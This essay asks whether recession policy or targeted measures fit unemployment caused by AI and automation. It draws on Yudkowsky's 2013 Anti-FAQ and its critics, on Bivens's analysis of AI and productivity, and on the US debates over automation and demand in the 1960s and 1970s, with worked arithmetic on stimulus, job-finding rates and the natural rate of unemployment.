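# Is recession policy the right response to unemployment caused by automation?

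## Kinds of unemployment and the policies meant for each

Recession policy is what governments and central banks do when people lose work because spending has fallen. They cut interest rates, cut taxes or raise public spending, so that customers return and employers hire again. Economists were already arguing in the 1930s about whether the same measures help people who lose work to machines, and they are arguing about it again because of artificial intelligence (AI).

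Suppose Ruth and Neil are billing clerks at two different furniture makers. Ruth's employer loses customers in a slump, has fewer invoices to send, and lays her off. Neil's employer is selling more furniture than ever, but lays him off because it has bought software that prepares the invoices. In the first weeks their situations are the same, since both have lost their wages, still owe rent, and count as unemployed. But they might get back to work in different ways. If customers return, Ruth's old employer will have more invoices to send and a reason to rehire her. Neil's old employer could double its sales and still use the software to prepare all the invoices. He needs some other job, and it isn't obvious that more spending would create one he could get.

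Billing is a realistic example. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, the Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) place billing clerks in their most exposed group of occupations, where AI could at least halve the time needed for roughly three-quarters or more of the tasks. Their score measures potential time savings and doesn't prove that these are already happening.

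### Four kinds of unemployment

US statistics count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for one and have looked for work in the past four weeks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed because they had not looked recently or could not start. Someone who gives up searching therefore drops out of the rate without having found work. These figures don't show why people are out of work, so economists use four terms to distinguish the causes.

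Frictional unemployment is the ordinary time between jobs. Marketplace's *Could the U.S. ever attain 100% employment* (2024) gives as examples people who quit before finding a better job and graduates looking for their first. Some people are always in this position, which is why the unemployment rate stays above zero even in a boom.

Cyclical unemployment, the kind Ruth has, comes from too little aggregate demand (total spending on an economy's goods and services) and falls when spending recovers.

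Structural unemployment persists even when spending is adequate, because the unemployed do not match the available work at the going wage. They may have the wrong skills or live in the wrong town, or the openings may pay less than they will accept. If six in ten job seekers come from office jobs but only three in ten openings are in offices, some of the office workers will stay jobless even in a strong economy until they retrain, move or settle for other work.

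Technological unemployment is joblessness that begins when machines or software take over work. John Maynard Keynes called it "a new disease" in 1930 (quoted in Ahn and Carollo). Wang and Wong still use the term in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, which models an economy where AI learns from workers, raises productivity, and displaces the workers if they and their employers fail to agree on new terms. The term covers how joblessness starts but not what keeps it going, so it overlaps with the other three kinds.

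Neil's unemployment could be any of the three kinds, depending on what happens to the money the software saves his employer. That money goes into lower prices, higher profits or better pay for the remaining staff. If the people who receive it mostly save it and nobody borrows it to spend, total spending is too low, and Neil is cyclically unemployed even though he lost his job to software. If they spend it, other businesses get more orders. When one of those businesses wants somebody with Neil's skills, he is out of work for a few weeks and his unemployment is frictional. When the orders are for nursing care and electrical work, and he can do neither, his unemployment is structural.

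Ruth's case can change too. The longer people are out of work, the more their skills erode and the harder it gets to find a job, an effect that economists call hysteresis. If the slump lasts three years, her cyclical unemployment may become structural. After the recession that began in late 2007, the share of the jobless who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more was nearly twice as high as in the deep recession of the 1980s, according to *Assessing Maximum Employment* by Kugler (2025), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The four terms describe causes, and several causes can be present at once in one country or one person. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy*, expects that AI may change some parts of the labor market structurally but not others.

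### How a rate cut or a deficit creates jobs

The Federal Reserve sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. When it lowers the range, banks can borrow more cheaply, and competition pushes them to charge less for mortgages, car loans and business credit. Some households that had put off buying a house now buy one, along with furniture for it, and some firms order equipment they had been doing without. Suppliers first meet the extra orders by selling from stock and adding overtime, then hire if the orders keep coming. The new employees spend their wages, which increases sales at other businesses.

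A rate increase works through the same steps in the opposite direction. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve's policy committee voted 12–0 to raise its target range (Federal Reserve, 2026). Six weeks later, Fed chairman Warsh reported that credit had tightened for some businesses and households, much as the committee expected (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*).

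A government deficit raises demand more directly. The government spends more than it collects in taxes and borrows the difference. If it orders a bridge, the builder hires workers. If it sends out checks or cuts taxes, households spend part of the money and save the rest. Suppose everyone spends 50 cents of each extra dollar they receive on things made in the country. A dollar of public spending then leads to 50 cents of further purchases, then 25 cents, and so on, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 dollars. If people spend only 30 cents of each extra dollar, the total is about 1.43 dollars. This calculation assumes that extra orders lead to extra production and that the central bank does not raise interest rates in response.

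Both assumptions are reasonable while the economy has slack, meaning workers and equipment that more spending could put to use without raising inflation. They become less reasonable as unemployment falls toward the natural rate, the unemployment rate below which further stimulus mainly raises inflation. Ahn and Carollo treat the natural rate as the sum of frictional and structural unemployment. Stimulus should stop working there because the people still looking for work are either between jobs or unsuited to the openings. An employer with new orders has to hire from other employers by offering more pay, and those employers have to match the offer or lose staff. Firms recover the cost by raising prices, while output hardly grows because few additional people are working. Once people expect the higher inflation, they build it into the next round of wages and prices. Eventually the central bank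 raises interest rates to stop it, which eliminates whatever jobs the stimulus had added.

If most of the unemployed are like the mismatched version of Neil, the economy reaches that point while many people are still out of work. Cook (2026) raised this possibility in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, arguing that in a productivity boom, a rise in unemployment may not mean more slack, and lower interest rates may then be unable to reverse it without adding to inflation.

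Economists cannot observe the natural rate directly, however, and their estimates differ. Kugler reported estimates for the end of 2024 of 4.1 to 4.3% from models based on trends in the labor force and in hiring and job loss, 4.2% from a method based on job openings, and about 5% from a model that also used inflation. In a labor force of 170 million, the gap between 4.1 and 5% is about 1.5 million people, who would count as slack under the lowest estimate but not under the highest.

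Policymakers have set their estimates of the natural rate of unemployment both too low and too high. In the 1960s economists commonly put the rate at 4%, and the Fed was slow to raise that figure when the baby boomers, who were young and more often jobless, entered the workforce. By Kugler's account, this mistake helped keep policy too loose and inflation high through the 1970s. In June 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the lowest level of unemployment that the U.S. economy can sustain?*, its policymakers expected unemployment to settle between 5 and 6% in the longer run. By 2019 unemployment was 3.5%, and inflation had not picked up. If the Fed had treated 5% as a floor and raised interest rates to keep unemployment from falling below it, many people who found work in those years probably would not have.

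Inflation can also leave no room for stimulus, for reasons that have little to do with workers' skills. *Estimating Natural Rates of Unemployment* (Bok, Crump and colleagues, 2023) found that after the pandemic the longer-run unemployment rate had barely moved, while the rate needed to avoid inflation in the short run had risen to as much as 6%. Late 2026 looks somewhat similar. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record unemployment of 4.1% and inflation of 3.8% in August. Fed staff attributed the rise in inflation over the year mostly to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and higher prices for technology goods. With inflation that far above its 2% goal, the Fed has little room to cut rates, even if automation is putting billing clerks out of work.

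### Hiring and job loss in one formula

The unemployment rate depends on how fast people become unemployed and how fast they stop being so. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who lose or leave work and become unemployed in a month. The job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. In a conversation that the Richmond Fed (2026), one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, published, the speakers compared the unemployed to the water in a bathtub. The level holds steady when as much runs in as drains out. If *u* is the unemployment rate, the monthly inflow is *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force and the outflow is *f* × *u*. Setting them equal gives

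*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

Ahn and Carollo's averages for 2012 to 2026, weighted by the size of each group of workers, are about *s* = 1.3% and *f* = 27%. The formula then gives 0.013/0.283, or about 4.6%. The unemployment rates in the same data average slightly more, about 4.9%, and Ahn and Carollo attribute such gaps to errors in measuring the flows. The formula also ignores people who enter or leave the labor force, but it is still accurate enough to show which rate is driving unemployment.

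If the monthly job-finding rate falls from 27% to 22% and the separation rate stays at 1.3%, unemployment rises by about a percentage point, to about 5.6% (0.013/0.233). Four-fifths of that rise happens within six months. In today's labor force, the extra percentage point is about 1.7 million people. Unemployment rises because the average search lengthens from 3.7 months (1/0.27) to 4.5 months (1/0.22), even though no employer lays off anyone it would otherwise have kept. To get the same rise from separations alone, the separation rate would have to go from 1.3% to about 1.6%.

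A fall in *f* from 27% to 22% could come from weak spending, because firms with few orders post few openings. It could also come from mismatch, where there are plenty of openings but job seekers can't fill them. The formula gives 5.6% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as job openings, wages and inflation.

The ambiguity matters in practice because the recent rise in US unemployment came through the job-finding rate, *f*. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, trace the rise almost entirely to people leaving unemployment more slowly. Separations have stayed low. In October 2026, 1.56 million people, about 1% of the employed, moved from employment to unemployment (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Force Flows Employed to Unemployed*, 2026).

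### What each policy is for

Macroeconomic repair means restoring aggregate demand through interest rates, government spending or tax cuts. It helps Ruth most, and it doesn't require anyone to find out why a particular person lost a job.

A targeted response is aid limited to workers, occupations or places harmed by a specific cause, such as retraining for people whom AI has displaced. Cook thinks education and workforce policies may suit AI-related joblessness better than interest rates do, because they can be more targeted. A targeted response would suit Neil if his trouble is mismatch. But somebody has to establish that AI displaced him, which could be hard when a clerk's employer bought the software during a slump.

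General insurance supports anyone who loses work, whatever the cause. The main example is unemployment insurance, which Ruth and Neil would both receive on the same terms. It replaces part of a lost wage but does not retrain anyone. Because recipients spend most of the money, it also props up demand a little.

A structural response is a lasting change in who receives income, who owns capital, what the government taxes, or which jobs exist. Examples include a permanent public jobs program and a yearly payment to every citizen from a publicly owned investment fund.

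Economists use the word "structural" for both a kind of unemployment and a kind of policy, which is confusing because neither implies the other. Retraining Neil as an electrician is a targeted response to structural unemployment. The yearly payment is a structural response, but a country with no structural unemployment might still adopt it, for instance because profits were taking a growing share of national income and few people owned stock.

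Either policy fails when used for the wrong kind of unemployment. If the government retrains Ruth while spending is still too low, she finishes the course and finds nobody hiring. If the central bank cuts interest rates when Neil's problem is mismatch, prices rise and he stays out of work. Barr holds that monetary policy can deal with cyclical conditions but not structural ones, and warned that policymakers could find it difficult to tell in real time which they were facing.

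## The argument that joblessness calls for macroeconomic repair

If policymakers can't easily tell cyclical from structural unemployment while it is happening, as Barr warned, they need some presumption to start from. One camp presumes that spending is too low, even when machines are visibly taking over work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher rather than an economist, made much of the case in 2013, when US unemployment was still high after the financial crisis and news articles were blaming AI. The argument of his *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) runs roughly as follows:

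1. Automation has eliminated most jobs before, and people found others. In developed countries farmers went from 95% of the population to 2% over about four centuries, and the other 93% are not unemployed.
2. The job losses of 2008 followed trouble in the financial system. There was no sudden leap in productivity to explain them.
3. Years later, people still could not get back even the kinds of jobs they had held before the crisis, as people had after earlier recessions.
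4. So re-employment itself had broken down, and the cause must be something that had changed since 1950. Automation had been going on all along.

Yudkowsky suspected that the causes of unemployment were central banks that had let total spending fall too far and rules that made hiring harder. The rules he listed included occupational licenses, the legal risks of hiring, and taxes and benefit cuts that together might take 70 cents or more of each extra dollar a poor family earned. As evidence, he cited Australia, where the central bank had kept total spending growing steadily and employment had not dropped. He also cited Germany, where unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012 after it reformed its labor market, even though it had twice as many robots per person as the United States.

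Two countries are weak evidence. Readers who commented on the essay credited Australia's record to selling raw materials to China, and said that Germany's record looked better than it was because its statistics counted people in temporary one-euro-an-hour jobs as employed. Cutting interest rates also doesn't remove licensing laws, so the argument supports recession policy only to the extent that weak spending, rather than such rules, caused the joblessness.

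### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky illustrated re-employment with a hypothetical economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes 2 units of labor and a bun takes 1. With 30 units of labor, 20 go into hot dogs and 10 into buns, which gives 10 of each. Then a machine halves the labor needed for a hot dog. A hot dog in a bun now takes 2 units instead of 3, so the same 30 units produce 15 of each. Five units of labor have moved from hot dogs to buns, nobody is out of work, and output is 50% higher.

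Someone who assumed that people would still eat only 10 hot dogs would expect 10 units of labor to be idle, since 10 hot dogs in buns now take only 20 units. Economists call this reasoning the lump of labor fallacy because it treats the amount of work to be done as fixed. The history of farming shows that it is a mistake over centuries, but not that the 10 units can never be idle. Extending the example shows when they would be.

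Suppose each unit of labor is one worker paid $1, and prices just cover wages. Customers used to spend $30 on 10 hot dogs in buns at $3 each. Automation then lowers the price to $2. If customers still spend $30, they buy 15 and all 30 workers have jobs. If they buy 10 and keep the other $10 as cash, 10 workers are idle, and a government or central bank can put them all back to work by getting that $10 spent. If sellers left the price at $3, it would need to raise spending further, because selling 15 would take $45.

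Now suppose customers are happy to spend, but hot-dog makers don't know how to bake. The 10 bakers still make 10 buns. Filling them takes only 10 hot-dog makers, so the other 10 are idle. Unemployment is again one-third, but this time extra spending only drives up the price of buns. Teaching five of the idle hot-dog makers to bake would get all 10 back to work, since each new baker creates a need for one more hot-dog maker.

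People might also prefer to eat the same amount and work less, in which case each of the 30 could work two-thirds of the old hours. A 2013 article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that if technology cut the demand for labor by a quarter, everyone might work a quarter fewer hours, with nobody unemployed. One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that this would happen by itself, because each employee brings some fixed costs and an employer would therefore rather have one person for 40 hours than two for 20 each.

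### When re-employment fails

The good outcome of 15 hot dogs in 15 buns depends on total spending holding up, workers being able to change jobs, and human labor remaining worth hiring. Each of these assumptions is hard to defend in at least one historical case.

The hard case for spending is the one Yudkowsky was writing about. He believed that total US spending had already returned to its pre-crisis level, so the missing jobs puzzled him. A reader pointed out that spending, though back to its old level, was still far below its old trend. If spending normally grows by 5% a year, it should be about 28% higher after five years, and people had signed mortgages and wage contracts expecting something like that growth. The reader added that unemployment still had its usual relation to output. On this account, the unemployment came from too little spending and had no new cause. That is a better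 argument for macroeconomic repair than Yudkowsky's own, and the later fall in unemployment, to 3.5% by 2019, fits it well.

Whether workers can change jobs may depend on how long we are prepared to wait. In a reply that Yudkowsky added to the essay, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that Britain's industrial machines date from the 1770s or 1780s, but the big wage gains for British workers came only in the 1840s. Someone on Cowen's blog objected that steam-powered machinery did not spread through most industries until the 1830s and 1840s, which would make the delay much shorter. Cowen's evidence also concerns wages more than unemployment. Still, even if workers found new jobs over four centuries as a whole, that period could include fifty very bad years.

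The motor car left horses with almost no work that a machine couldn't do better, which challenges the assumption that labor remains worth hiring. Suppose a truck does a horse's daily hauling for $5, and the horse's feed and stable cost $8. The horse can pull as well as ever, but nobody will pay more than $5 for a day of its work. Economists often answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It implies that there is some task at which the horse is least bad, but not that the task will pay enough to keep the horse. If demand for haulage doubles, people will buy more trucks instead of using horses. Kevin Drum applied the same reasoning to people in *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (Mother Jones, 2013). He argued that a machine that could do anything a human can would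 boost growth, but the growth would put more robots to work instead of more people.

Yudkowsky conceded that this could happen. He deferred to an analysis by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines at first make people more productive and wages rise with computing power. Later, machines may take over so many tasks that wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Yudkowsky added in the comments that he would be proved wrong if sentiment became the only remaining reason to hire a human and only a few owners of capital could afford human hairdressers.

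He was sure that 2013 was nowhere near that stage, since plenty of people would still have hired a cook or a driver if they could have afforded one. He also doubted that it would ever come, because he expected an AI capable of most human work to improve itself far beyond human ability before it had time to crowd people out of their jobs.

Some of this argument is now dated. Computer vision was the main role Yudkowsky could think of for AI in automation, and he treated automation as too slow and steady to explain a sudden loss of jobs. By 2026 Ahn and Carollo were measuring how much time AI could save on a billing clerk's tasks. If AI makes automation less steady, its long history is no longer a reason to look for another cause of sudden job losses.

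### A target for total spending

Yudkowsky's favored remedy was for central banks to target nominal GDP, the total spent in dollars on what a country produces, without adjusting for inflation. The central bank announces a path, such as growth of 5% a year. If spending grows by only 4% one year, the bank aims for about 6% the next to get back to the path. A bank with an ordinary 2% inflation target would aim for 2% again even after a year of 1% inflation.

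He chose a quantity measured in dollars because a central bank controls the supply of dollars but can't directly decide how many people have jobs. If every firm knows that customers as a group will have 5% more to spend next year, though, firms have less reason to lay people off in anticipation of a slump. In the hot-dog economy, the bank would keep at least $30 flowing to the sellers whatever machines they bought.

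The economist Stephen Williamson objected that after a shock like that of 2008, the target could oblige a central bank to keep interest rates low for too long to make up the shortfall. Scott Sumner, an advocate of the target, replied on Econlib that the shortfall would have been much smaller. Spending today depends on how much people expect to be spent in the future, so he thought spending would have fallen far less if the Fed had adopted a 5% target in 2007, which is plausible but hard to check.

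The target also does not always justify stimulus. If the prices of everything in GDP rose by 3.8% a year, the inflation rate the Fed recorded for August 2026, real growth of 1.2% would be enough to meet the 5% target.

Yudkowsky also made the more general point that a remedy doesn't have to undo whatever first caused the problem, which I think matters more than the choice of target. Even if labor regulation caused Europe's unemployment, he wrote, steadier growth in total spending might mostly cure it. Likewise, a rate cut could help Neil, the clerk who lost his job to billing software, by leading another firm to hire him, even if his old employer kept the software. But the remedy must still address whatever is keeping people unemployed now.

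### Objections from gwern and other readers

The most thorough criticism came from the pseudonymous essayist gwern, in the comments. Gwern objected, among other things, to Yudkowsky's argument that steady automation can't explain a sudden loss of jobs. Yudkowsky had also suggested that employers avoid hiring because they dislike unpleasant risks, and gwern asked why they wouldn't put off firing for the same reason. A firm might keep five clerks for years after software could have replaced three of them, then let the three go when a slump forced it to cut costs. When sales recovered, it would have no reason to rehire them. Automation and the recession would then both have caused the job losses, though the timing of the layoffs would point only to the recession.

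This seems to me a serious hole in the argument. In his reply, Yudkowsky moved on to why the people who lost their jobs couldn't find others, as people had for centuries.

Gwern argued that machines used to replace muscle and were now starting to replace thought. Gwern suggested taking a kind, honest young man with an IQ of 70 down Main Street and counting the job offers. Yudkowsky answered that such people had done laundry in 1920, that humans were still doing laundry, and that regulations, taxes and paperwork were more likely obstacles than robots. Gwern replied that laundry had become more complicated and customers fussier, and that the farm work that once employed many such people had gone.

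Another reader told a story to explain why the trouble might start only now. A farmer with three sons buys three machines, one after another. The cleverest son becomes a scientist, and the second becomes a clerk. The third machine replaces a son who can do only farm work. Neither side of this exchange had much data. Yudkowsky called gwern's comment the most impressive argument he had seen for the position, while gwern admitted not knowing how much of American unemployment was due to automation.

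One reader, who believed that automation was destroying jobs faster than the economy could create them, looked for data to test this. If it were true, more people should have been leaving jobs each month than in the past. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of employees leaving their jobs each month, for any reason, had fallen from 4.0% in December 2000 to 3.2%. The reader declared the hypothesis false, then became less sure after finding that the number of temporary workers had risen by half in four years. The test was weak anyway, because people also quit less when jobs are scarce. A count of positions that employers eliminate and never refill would be more informative.

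Yudkowsky had also insisted that future AI can't cause present unemployment. A reader replied that expectations of future AI can. An employer who thinks software will do a job in five years may not bother to train anyone for it today.

### Bivens on AI and productivity

Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group in Washington, updated the argument in early 2026. His briefing, *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, starts from the definition of productivity as output per hour of work. If firms use AI to make as much as before with fewer people, output per hour must rise. So a wave of job losses from AI must come with faster productivity growth.

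Faster growth would not prove that people were staying unemployed, because spending the extra income creates jobs in other industries. If that income goes unspent, Bivens wrote, the answer is "a straightforward Keynesian solution", meaning macroeconomic repair.

Weak productivity growth is good evidence against mass displacement by AI, but it can't rule out a million clerks moving into worse jobs. About 163 million Americans have jobs. If AI displaced 1 million of them in a year and total output stayed the same, productivity would rise by about 0.6%. If all 1 million found new jobs of average productivity, output would rise, but productivity would still be up by about 0.6%. If their new jobs were half as productive as the average, productivity would rise by only about 0.3%, which is easy to miss among the usual ups and downs.

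Bivens then asked how unusual an AI boom would be. He took a low forecast from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.15 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a high forecast of 1.5 points from the bank Goldman Sachs. The bank expected about a third of its figure to replace gains from other technologies. Even without subtracting that third, Bivens found that the United States had been through changes of this size.

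| Change in annual productivity growth | Size in percentage points | How typical workers fared, in Bivens's view |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the 1970s | about −1.7 | Poorly |
| Speed-up of the mid-to-late 1990s | about +1.5 | Well |
| AI, Acemoglu's forecast | +0.15 | |
| AI, Goldman Sachs's forecast | +1.5 | |

Other data support the comparison. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts US productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half the rate during the boom of 1995 to 2004. Adding Goldman's 1.5 points would bring growth back to about 3%.

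The forecasts are the weak point because they date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has become far more capable since, so 1.5 points is no longer a safe upper limit. Fortune (2026) reported in February the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office first included a productivity gain from AI in its projections, a step that CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* criticized as premature. Even a doubling from the rate of the 2010s would stay within the range that Bivens described. His comparison has held so far, but it is reassuring only about gains of that size.

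If productivity grew by 3% a year and output by 2.2%, as it did in 2025, employers would need about 0.8% less labor each year, equivalent to 1.3 million jobs. Extra spending could plausibly make up the difference. Suppose instead that AI added 5 points to productivity growth, raising it from 1.5% to 6.5%. With the same growth in output, employers would need about 4% less labor each year, equivalent to more than 6 million jobs. If a government tried to raise spending fast enough to match, millions of people would have to change occupations every year, and the new spending would have to go to things that people still make.

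The national average can also hide a shock concentrated in some occupations. If a 1.5-point gain came entirely from occupations that account for a tenth of all work, productivity in those occupations would be rising by 15% a year.

Bivens was more worried about an AI bust than about displacement. Stock prices were about 40 times earnings in his data, and a fall to 30 would wipe out roughly $10 trillion of household wealth. People cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, so consumption would drop by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. If investment in data centers and software slumped too, the combined loss could approach 1% of GDP, which he thought might be nearly enough to cause a recession. AI would in one sense have caused the resulting unemployment, but the people who lost work would be in the same position as Ruth, whose employer ran out of customers.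 In his slides for the briefing, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens called for a standard Keynesian response to such a bust.

In practice he meant lower interest rates and larger unemployment benefits, food assistance and child tax credits. He saw some room for rate cuts when he wrote, but by September 2026 the Fed was raising rates to fight inflation. The response might therefore have to rely more on fiscal policy, unless a bust also lowered inflation.

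Bivens did not think stimulus was enough by itself, either. He said the United States had been terrible at helping workers displaced by technology or trade, and should get better at it with or without AI. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blamed the power of employers more than the machines. In a May 2026 webinar from the Economic Policy Institute (2026), the two economists recommended stronger social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and sustained low unemployment as the best AI policy. Recession policy can help keep unemployment low, but the other two recommendations would take lasting changes in law.

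## Three earlier disputes over automation and weak demand

American policymakers have previously had to judge whether unemployment came from automation or weak demand. In the early 1960s and again after 2008, many people blamed machines for unemployment that came mostly from weak spending. In the 1970s, policymakers made the opposite mistake and kept stimulating an economy that had less slack than they thought.

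### The automation scare of the 1960s

Unemployment was about 3% when the Korean War ended in 1953. Each recovery after that left it higher than the one before, and in the next recession it rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) quotes a February 1961 Time article in which many labor experts put much of the blame on automation. Factories were producing more with fewer people, machines were starting to take over office work, and the new industries had few jobs for unskilled workers.

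Senior officials disagreed about the cause. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, believed that structural unemployment was persisting even in times of general prosperity, according to Time's *State of Business*. Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed poor business conditions. His council attributed these to "fiscal drag", in which federal tax revenue grew faster than federal spending as incomes rose in a recovery. This drained demand from the economy and stalled the recovery before it reached full employment. Heller proposed a large tax cut, which he expected to lower unemployment to 4%.

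Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, was the best-known critic of this view. He looked back on the dispute in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979). He argued that economic change had twisted the demand for labor away from people with little schooling and toward people with a lot. Farms were shedding workers while schools, hospitals and research laboratories were hiring. Killingsworth accepted that fiscal drag was real, but he thought a big tax cut would run into shortages of skilled workers and cause inflation before unemployment fell to 4%. The council predicted that the groups with the most unemployment would gain the most.

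The government tried both remedies, on very different scales. In May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand people over four years, and Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962. Early in 1964, it passed a tax cut that eventually came to $13 billion. While the council was arguing for the cut, the retraining program had about $130 million, a hundredth as much.

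Some people thought neither remedy would work. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum about nuclear weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that such machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, but that most people could buy those goods only if they had jobs. As machines replaced workers, those workers would buy less, and other people would lose work too.

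This is partly an argument about weak demand, but the signers doubted that ordinary stimulus could keep up, because output already had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising. They also thought the official count of 4 million unemployed missed another 4 million, many of whom had given up looking for work or never started. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. The White House replied that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission to study the effects of technology.

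The memorandum's forecast was badly wrong. It warned that private industry might soon create hardly any jobs, but private employers added more than 9 million between 1964 and 1969. Unemployment was 5.4% when the tax cut passed, 4.1% at the end of 1965 and 3.3% in early 1969. According to Time, an official report had warned in 1963 that unemployment would reach 7% by 1967 if trends continued.

### What the national commission concluded

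Johnson got his commission, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in August 1964. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and, later, Thomas Watson of IBM. By the time it published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), unemployment had fallen to 4.0%. The commission concluded that technological change helped determine which people lost their jobs, while total demand mostly determined how many were out of work and for how long.

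The commission supported this with arithmetic. If output per hour grows by 2.8% a year, the labor force grows by 1.9%, and average hours shrink by 0.3%, output has to grow by about 4.4% a year (2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3) to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew by only 2.4% a year, and the commission estimated that another 0.4 points a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment over that period. Growth averaged 4.6% from 1960 to 1965, and unemployment fell.

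However, the arithmetic can't show that weak demand was the cause, because slower productivity growth would also have kept unemployment down. The commission acknowledged this but rejected slower growth in productivity because it would have made the country poorer. That is a good reason to prefer stimulus, but stimulus works only if the unemployed can do the jobs it creates.

The better evidence was that unemployment fell most among the least educated. In 1965 it fell from 7.6 to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1% among those who had stopped at high school, and from 1.5 to 1.4% among college graduates. If new technology had made the least educated unemployable, their unemployment rate should not have fallen much during the boom.

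The commission compared the labor market to a line of job seekers, with the ones employers most want at the front. Employers hire from the front and stop when they have enough people. When demand is weak, the people left at the back, many of whom have little schooling, look unemployable. When demand rises, employers hire further down the line. Someone studying only the people left at the back could easily blame a lack of skills for unemployment caused by weak demand.

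### Killingsworth's reply

Killingsworth thought his opponents had credited the tax cut with a fall in unemployment that was mostly due to other factors. Of the 2.1-point fall between early 1964 and 1969, he attributed 0.9 points to the Vietnam War, because the draft took young men out of the civilian labor force and led others to enroll in college. He attributed another 0.5 points to the expansion of job programs whose participants were counted as employed, unlike those in similar programs in the 1930s, and 0.2 points to other changes in definitions. He estimated that without these factors unemployment would have fallen only 0.5 points, to about 4.9%.

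This is a fair objection to crediting the tax cut with the whole fall, but it is less persuasive against the idea that demand had been weak. Unemployment had fallen by 1.3 points by the end of 1965, early in the war build-up and before the definitions changed again in 1967. Even if the job programs had already had the full effect he estimated for 1969, 0.8 points would remain, and the draft would have to explain a good part of that within a few months for his conclusion to hold.

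War orders are also a form of aggregate demand. Killingsworth reported that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries, and he treated this as evidence against his opponents. But if a factory hires unemployed people when the government orders more helicopters, those people were employable and had been out of work because demand was too low.

Prachowny (2000), in *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, strongly criticizes how Heller and his successors managed the economy. Yet his estimates, which compare the economy with and without the tax cut, show that the tax cut closed a gap of about $30 billion between what the country was producing and what it could produce.

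Killingsworth had a stronger point about people with little schooling. He found that the number of less-educated men with jobs fell between 1965 and 1969, despite the boom. Some of these men would have retired, but others may have given up looking for work, and both would lower the group's unemployment rate without anyone finding a job. The commission's figures for 1965 don't rule this out.

Full employment also didn't undo the harm to particular places and occupations. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and parts of Appalachia had little other work. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, and many of those who left, a large number of them Black, ended up poor in cities. The commission wanted the government to provide 500,000 public jobs for the people employers hired last, and asked Congress to study a minimum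 income. Its members blamed weak demand for the level of unemployment but didn't think stimulus would be enough.

### The 1970s and the cost of too much stimulus

Killingsworth had expected inflation to take off before unemployment fell to 4%, but it didn't. Consumer prices rose by less than 2% in 1965. However, the commission wanted unemployment at 3.5% or lower by early 1967, and inflation was above 5% by 1969. The stimulus had been easy to start but was hard to stop. John Kenneth Galbraith had warned Kennedy in 1962 that tax cuts are difficult to reverse, and according to Prachowny, Congress did not pass an offsetting tax increase until 1968, after years of rising war spending.

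Policymakers were also slow to raise their 4% estimate of the natural rate. Later estimates for the 1970s are nearer 6%. In *The Quest for Prosperity Without Inflation* (2003) and related papers, the economist Athanasios Orphanides found that the figures officials had at the time showed far more slack than the revised figures do. Productivity growth had slowed, and officials took years to recognize that the economy could no longer produce as much as the old trend implied. Orphanides concluded that even a policy rule of the kind economists now recommend would have led to high inflation if officials had applied it to the data they had.

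A simple version of such a rule shows why. Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate at 2% plus inflation. It adds half a point for each point of inflation above 2%, and subtracts one point for each point of unemployment above the natural rate. If the natural rate is really 6% and the bank believes it is 4%, the bank sees two points of slack that don't exist and sets its rate two points too low. Inflation then rises until the half-point term makes up the difference, so it settles at 6% instead of 2% (0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2), and unemployment is no lower in the long run.

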